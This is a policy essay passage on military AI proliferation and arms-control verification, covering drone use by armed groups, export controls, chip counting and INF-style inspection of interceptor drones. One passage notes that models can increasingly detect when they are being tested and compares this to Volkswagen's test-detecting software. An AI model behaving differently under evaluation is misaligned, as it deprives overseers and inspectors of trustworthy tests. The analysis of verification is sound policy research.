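Armed groups have mostly needed drones, not AI. Iran has supplied drone technology to Hamas and Hezbollah, according to The Cipher Brief. ISIS bought small commercial drones for surveillance and used them to drop grenades during the battle for Mosul. A remote pilot watched through the drone's camera and decided where to drop the grenade. Many of the long-range drones that Yemen's Houthis launch fly to coordinates entered beforehand. Neither type is an autonomous weapon, because the software does not select the target.

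The clearest report of more autonomous weapons comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones the year before, and that these could attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had chosen its own target, and the forces using them were allied with the recognised government in Tripoli.

The distinction between remotely piloted and autonomous drones matters for policy because armed groups face different obstacles in getting them. A group can buy a remotely piloted drone from a shop. An autonomous drone also needs software that recognises targets, but this software can run on a hobbyist's computer. The shared American and Chinese aim of keeping powerful models from such groups would therefore do little to stop them from making drones autonomous.

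### The case for refusing

Supporters of export controls can accept that other routes to the technology exist and still deny that refusing access backfires, because a delay is valuable if somebody uses it. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as a short window in which defenders can prepare. Six months is long enough to repair many serious software flaws, but not to redesign an air defence system or negotiate a treaty. Refusing access is therefore easier to justify for cyber tools than for most other military AI, provided that those with early access make the repairs.

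Even a state that gets a model may not know how to fight with it. In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers spread slowly because they were expensive and navies had to learn to run an airfield at sea. Suicide bombing was cheap, but some long-established armed groups never adopted it because it did not fit how they worked. A poor army could download a model and still lack the data, trained staff and secure networks to plan operations with it.

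In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) asked how far the spread of drones reflects states' interests and how far it reflects their capacity. The distinction helps explain why exclusion from access to military AI matters much more to some states than to others. South Korea has the engineers to turn an open-weight model into a military system, while Chad would need years of help to do so.

Experts have underestimated how quickly armies can learn to use new weapons. In 2016, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann predicted in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would not be decisive in wars between states, because air defences could shoot them down. But Azerbaijan used them to great effect against Armenia in 2020, and both armies in Ukraine now depend on them. AI may also lower the skill an army needs. A drone pilot needs weeks of practice to hit a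 moving vehicle despite jamming, but target-lock software automates the hardest part.

The most direct reply to the claim is that supplying every state is itself proliferation. A treaty or company that gave a hundred armies the same targeting software would spread it as widely in a year as smugglers and rival exporters might in a decade. CNAS (2017) recommended a compromise in which the United States would sell armed drones only to close partners that agreed to principles for their proper use. This keeps some of the benefit of supervision but excludes the states most likely to turn to another supplier.

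A simple example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose ten states want a capability. Each has a 20% chance of passing it to an armed group if it gets the capability from a rival supplier, and a 5% chance if it gets it under supervision.

| Policy | States with the capability | Expected transfers to armed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised access for all | 10 | 0.5 |
| Refusal, and two find another supplier | 2 | 0.4 |
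| Refusal, and four find another supplier | 4 | 0.8 |

Refusing access leads to more transfers than supervised access once more than a quarter of the states find another supplier, although fewer states have the capability even then. Two people who accept these facts could reasonably disagree, one preferring supervised access because they fear armed groups and the other preferring refusal because they fear wars between states.

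### Evidence that would settle it

The numbers in that table are invented, but researchers could estimate real ones by comparing states that a supplier refused with similar states it approved, and following both for several years. The results would support the claim if most refused states soon obtained something equivalent and were more likely than approved states to misuse it or pass it on. The case for supervised access would be much weaker if most refused states went without, or if approved states behaved no better.

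The change in American drone policy offers one such test. If Saudi Arabia receives its Reapers and buys fewer Chinese drones, American sales will have replaced less supervised ones. If it buys as many Chinese drones as before, American sales will only have added to the total.

To test whether exclusion drives states towards unsupervised AI, researchers could start with the eighteen days in June 2026 when the American government's order led Anthropic to switch off two models. If it does, foreign customers should have moved to open-weight models afterwards, especially customers with military work. Researchers could also compare countries that have trusted access to cyber-capable models with similar countries that don't. If agencies in both groups run the same open-weight models because these are cheap and private, giving more countries access would do little to slow the spread.

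## Whether compliance could be checked

A state that accepts limits on its military AI, or shares it with a rival, will want evidence that the other side is doing the same. The facts an inspector has to establish depend on the rule.

| Rule | What the inspector has to establish | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive-only | How an army uses a system | The army can change the software after the inspector leaves |
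| Equal access | That the owner shared the same system it uses itself | The owner may keep a better one elsewhere |
| Limit on possession | That a state has no forbidden chips, weights or weapons | Weights and small drones are easy to hide |

A limit on possession is the easiest kind of rule to enforce once an inspector finds something, because having the banned item is itself the violation, as with the uranium plants in the 1946 plan. Under a defensive-only rule, finding a stored drone usually doesn't establish a violation, because the drone could be meant for defense.

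### Proving that two models are the same

Some kinds of equal access need hardly any inspection. For example, if states have equal freedom to buy chips, each state knows whether its own order arrived. Checking whether a model has been shared is much harder.

Suppose the United States gives Brazil the weights of a model and claims that its own forces use the same one. Engineers can compute a hash of each country's file, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. If the hashes match, the files are identical. But someone still has to prove that the American chips are running that file. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, partly because chip makers and developers keep their hardware and software secret. The closest precedent he finds is the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

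Even a perfect match would not prove compliance, because the American forces could run a better model in another building, and Brazil can test only the models it knows about. Tests can also show that a model is able to do something, but researchers cannot yet establish the upper limit of what it can do, and models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Gorbachev doubted that the United States would share its missile shield at all. If the offer had been to share AI, he would also have had to question whether the shared version was the one American forces used.

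### Five ways to check

Inspectors could use several methods, and each would expose something that the inspected state wants to protect.

| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | How much computing a state has | Sites that a rival might sabotage | Usable for large sites, poor for small ones |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Model designs and customers' data | Needs inspectors on site, as remote checks are at an early stage |
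| Records of training and use | What code, data and requests the owner declared | Trade secrets and an army's plans | Code records are feasible, proof of training data needs more research |
| Inspecting weapons and test ranges | A weapon's range, sensors and explosive | Weak points that an enemy could exploit | Long practice with missiles, little with AI software |
| Investigating an incident | What one weapon did | Flight records and software | Works if the wreckage is readable |

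The most detailed design for the first three comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher's 2026 study adds 28 ways to check whether researchers are breaking such a treaty. Both are about frontier research, so they cover military AI only where armies depend on frontier models.

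### Counting chips

Under the draft treaty, checks would start at the few factories that make advanced chips, and these factories would account for each new chip. States would search for existing chips using supply records, electricity use, satellite images and intelligence. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to a monitored site, where inspectors would have continuing physical access.

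The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The 16-chip limit makes it very slow to break the ban in secret. At 40% of top speed, a group of that size would need:

> 10²² ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days
>
> 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 158 million seconds, or about five years

However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years of such progress, a secret group of 16 chips could do in 68 days what would take it five years today. They therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods.

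Research on new AI methods is hard to detect. About half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100 chips, according to a study that Scher cites. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small, and he considers secret data centres the most difficult problem.

A state that suspected another of hiding a site could request a challenge inspection at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members this right, and the inspected state may not refuse, but no member has ever used it. Under the draft AI treaty, an executive council initially made up of the United States and China would approve challenge inspections by consensus. That seems to let either country block an inspection of its own territory, which would make the right nearly useless against the two states that matter most.

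Like the abandoned American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, these limits would miss much of the AI that armies use in drones. Suppose a small program that recognises vehicles performs 10 billion operations on each image. Training takes about three times as many operations per image, and its developers show it 50 million images in all. The total is 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a six-thousandth of the amount at which monitoring would begin. One H100 could train the program in about an hour. The draft also explicitly exempts AI with a narrow purpose, such as self-driving cars.

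Fujimoto and Benz hope that limits on computing might suit military AI better than civilian AI, because they suspect computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems. They propose research to test this. Their suspicion may be correct for systems that plan whole campaigns, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise for small drones.

### Looking inside a data centre

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Training a model and running one tend to use power and memory differently, so software could classify a job as one or the other without reading its contents. But inspectors would need to see code or requests to learn whether a developer has broken a rule about methods or purposes.

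Scher suggests having an AI system read the developer's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, which would keep trade secrets from human inspectors. But the inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked or tampered with it. A developer could also keep a signed record of every version of its code, which would make the history harder to rewrite later. The proposed methods for proving which data went into a model are less advanced and not ready for use.

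Requests to a finished model are the most sensitive records. AI companies already scan them for forbidden uses. Under a defensive-only rule, an inspector would want to know whether an officer had asked a model to plan an invasion or to repel one, but no army would let foreigners read such requests. Automatic scanning would help only if the army trusted the scanner not to leak and its rival trusted the army not to use computers without the scanner.

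Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective ways to find a secret programme, and both are available now. The US financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30% of the fines it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A soldier who reports a secret weapon to foreign inspectors risks prison for espionage, so asylum for informants and their families, which Scher suggests, may matter more than money.

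### How inspectors told two missiles apart

Inspecting weapons has a longer history. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union planned to replace banned SS-20 missiles at some bases with SS-25s, which were legal because their range was 10,500 km. Both travelled in sealed canisters, and American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. They could tell the missiles apart because an SS-20 had three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 had one.

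Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the two countries solved this problem:

1. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured the neutrons coming from both types of missile at two Soviet bases. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks.
2. On later visits to converted bases, inspectors measured only the outside of each canister.
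3. If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile counted as legal. If not, the Soviet side had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

The method revealed little about the design of the warheads, and each inspection lasted at most 24 hours. A wide margin was workable because one warhead produces a different pattern of neutrons from three. Most importantly, a crew could not change the number of warheads by typing a command.

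Radiation detectors can also help show that a weapon is absent. According to Sandia National Laboratories, New START inspectors used them to confirm that objects Russia had declared non-nuclear contained no nuclear material. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes a trial inspection of the same kind, designed for a treaty that would remove nuclear weapons from storage sites at military bases. But a forbidden targeting program gives off nothing a detector could pick up. Fujimoto and Benz add that attempts to predict a model's behavior from its internal structure are not yet mature enough for experts to accept the results as proof.

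### A promise about software

The INF Treaty is also relevant to defensive claims that depend on software. Its text, published by the Reagan Library (1987), exempted ground-launched ballistic missiles that a state developed and tested "solely to intercept" objects not on the earth's surface. It also classified launchers by their test history, so if a state had tested one launcher with a banned missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher for banned missiles.

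The United States later built a missile defence system called Aegis Ashore in Romania and Poland. It used a type of launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles at land targets from warships. Russia said the system violated the INF Treaty. According to the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*, Pentagon official Brian McKeon replied that the land-based system lacked the software and fire-control equipment to launch a Tomahawk.

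*Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*, from the Federation of American Scientists, concludes that Russia's legal argument was wrong, because the United States had never launched a Tomahawk from such a launcher on land while the treaty was in force. But Russia had no way to check the software and had to rely on an American promise. In August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk more than 500 km from a launcher of that type bolted to a trailer. The Pentagon told Janes that this was not the same system as Aegis Ashore. That may be true, but the speed of the test shows that the physical launcher had done little to limit what the United States could do.

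The United States offered in January 2022 to discuss ways of confirming that the sites held no Tomahawks, in return for similar openness at two Russian missile bases (Arms Control Association, *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals*). Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. An inspection might not have satisfied President Putin anyway, since he seems to have objected mainly to any American missile defences in Europe.

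### Inspecting interceptor drones

Suppose two neighbouring states agree that their interceptor drones may attack only aircraft and missiles in flight. Each state has 1,000 of these drones, and each drone has a range of 15 km, a camera, a small computer and a light explosive charge.

Inspectors could begin with the hardware by flying an interceptor drone until its battery runs out, weighing its explosive charge and checking where its camera points. These tests would show that the drone cannot reach a distant airfield and probably cannot destroy a tank. But it could still hit a fuel truck or a group of soldiers, because a camera that can find a drone against the sky can usually find a truck when the interceptor dives. Hardware checks therefore limit the damage a violation could do, but they cannot show that the drone attacks only things in the air.

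Inspectors would therefore have to examine the software. If they read the program, they would learn how it recognises its targets, which could help their own army disguise its drones. Instead of reading it, they could test it by flying the interceptors past ground vehicles. If the interceptors attacked none in 300 trials, the inspectors could be about 95% confident that the interceptors would attack fewer than one in 100 under the same conditions.

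That result means little if the program can recognise a test. In 2015, American regulators exposed Volkswagen for selling cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A drone could just as easily be programmed to ignore trucks until it received a secret code.

Inspectors could also check whether all the drones in storage have the approved program. If 5% of them had a different one, comparing the software hashes of 60 randomly chosen drones with the approved program's hash would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. But a state that wanted to cheat could wait until after the inspection to load the forbidden software.

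The check fails most completely when software is updated. An army has legitimate reasons to change its software often, because the enemy keeps changing its drones and jamming. The two states could build computers that run only programs both have approved and that record each version. However, the owner could cheaply replace the computer, and inspectors would not discover the broken seal until their next visit. Joint approval would also let each state veto updates to its enemy's air defences, which no army would accept during a war.

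An operator who can steer the interceptor by radio can steer it into a truck, possibly without new software. The states could restrict the radio link to a command that calls off an attack, but that restriction would also depend on software.

The two states could copy the INF Treaty and agree that one test against a ground target makes every drone of that type illegal. But watching test ranges would help less than it did with missiles. Satellites and radar can follow a missile for 500 km, while a crew can practise with a small drone inside a hangar or on a simulator.

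Once fighting started, each army could require its interceptors to transmit a picture and their position just before impact. Jamming would leave gaps in these records, and the owner could delete any that showed a violation. The other side would have the wreckage to examine, but armies now have good reason to encrypt the chips in it. Investigators could read the software from Zaporizhzhia because nobody had encrypted the chip.

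Even readable wreckage might not prove a violation. If an interceptor hits a truck, the interceptor's owner can claim that it was chasing a low-flying drone and missed. Fujimoto and Benz warn that because AI systems fail in unpredictable ways, a state may be unable to explain even a real accident convincingly.

Many incidents would be stronger evidence than one. If interceptors that comply with a defensive-only rule hit something on the ground by accident once in every 200 attacks, 1,000 attacks should produce about five such hits. Forty would be very hard to explain as accidents. But the victim would have to suffer most of those hits before it had a strong case.

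### When imperfect checks are enough

Supporters of arms control can reply that inspectors don't have to catch every violation, only enough to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, point out that inspectors can count missiles but have to rely on risk assessment and well-chosen spot checks for things that are not physical. They cite a group of government experts who examined 21 possible ways to verify the ban on biological weapons and thought that some would work better in combination. For example, if three independent checks each have a 20% chance of finding a violation, the chance that at least one finds it is 49% (1 − 0.8³).

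Decades of negotiation have not produced a formal system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons, all of which also apply to AI: private firms as well as governments do the research, many countries are capable of it, and most of it has peaceful uses.

The chance of detection needed to deter a cheat depends on how much the cheat gains before being caught. Suppose a cheat gains 1 unit a month from a violation and loses 10 if caught. If monthly inspections each have a 20% chance of finding the violation, they will find it after five months on average, by which time the cheat has gained 5 and then loses 10. But monthly inspections would do almost nothing to deter a violation that made possible a surprise attack worth 20 on the first night.

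The interceptor agreement could therefore work better than one would expect from its checks on software. A state that secretly reprogrammed its drones to attack ground targets could hit trucks within 15 km of the border, but the damage would not win a war. If the drones had a range of 1,000 km, the same change might let the state destroy much of its neighbour's air force in one morning. Negotiators should limit range and explosive power first, since inspectors can measure both and an army cannot change either with a software update.

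Keeping the gains from cheating small is harder with frontier models. A state that secretly trained a model better at finding software flaws could start using it against its rivals the same week. Scher and colleagues accept that a state which kept its chips could abandon their treaty and move ahead quickly. If states scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others plenty of time to respond. The draft treaty still lets states keep their chips so that people can go on using existing models.

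Detection also deters violations only if the other side is willing to act on it. No court or world authority can settle a dispute about compliance, as Persi Paoli and colleagues note. Inspection rights under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and the United States later concluded from its own intelligence that Russia had built a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and kept the missile. President Trump cited the violation when he announced in 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).
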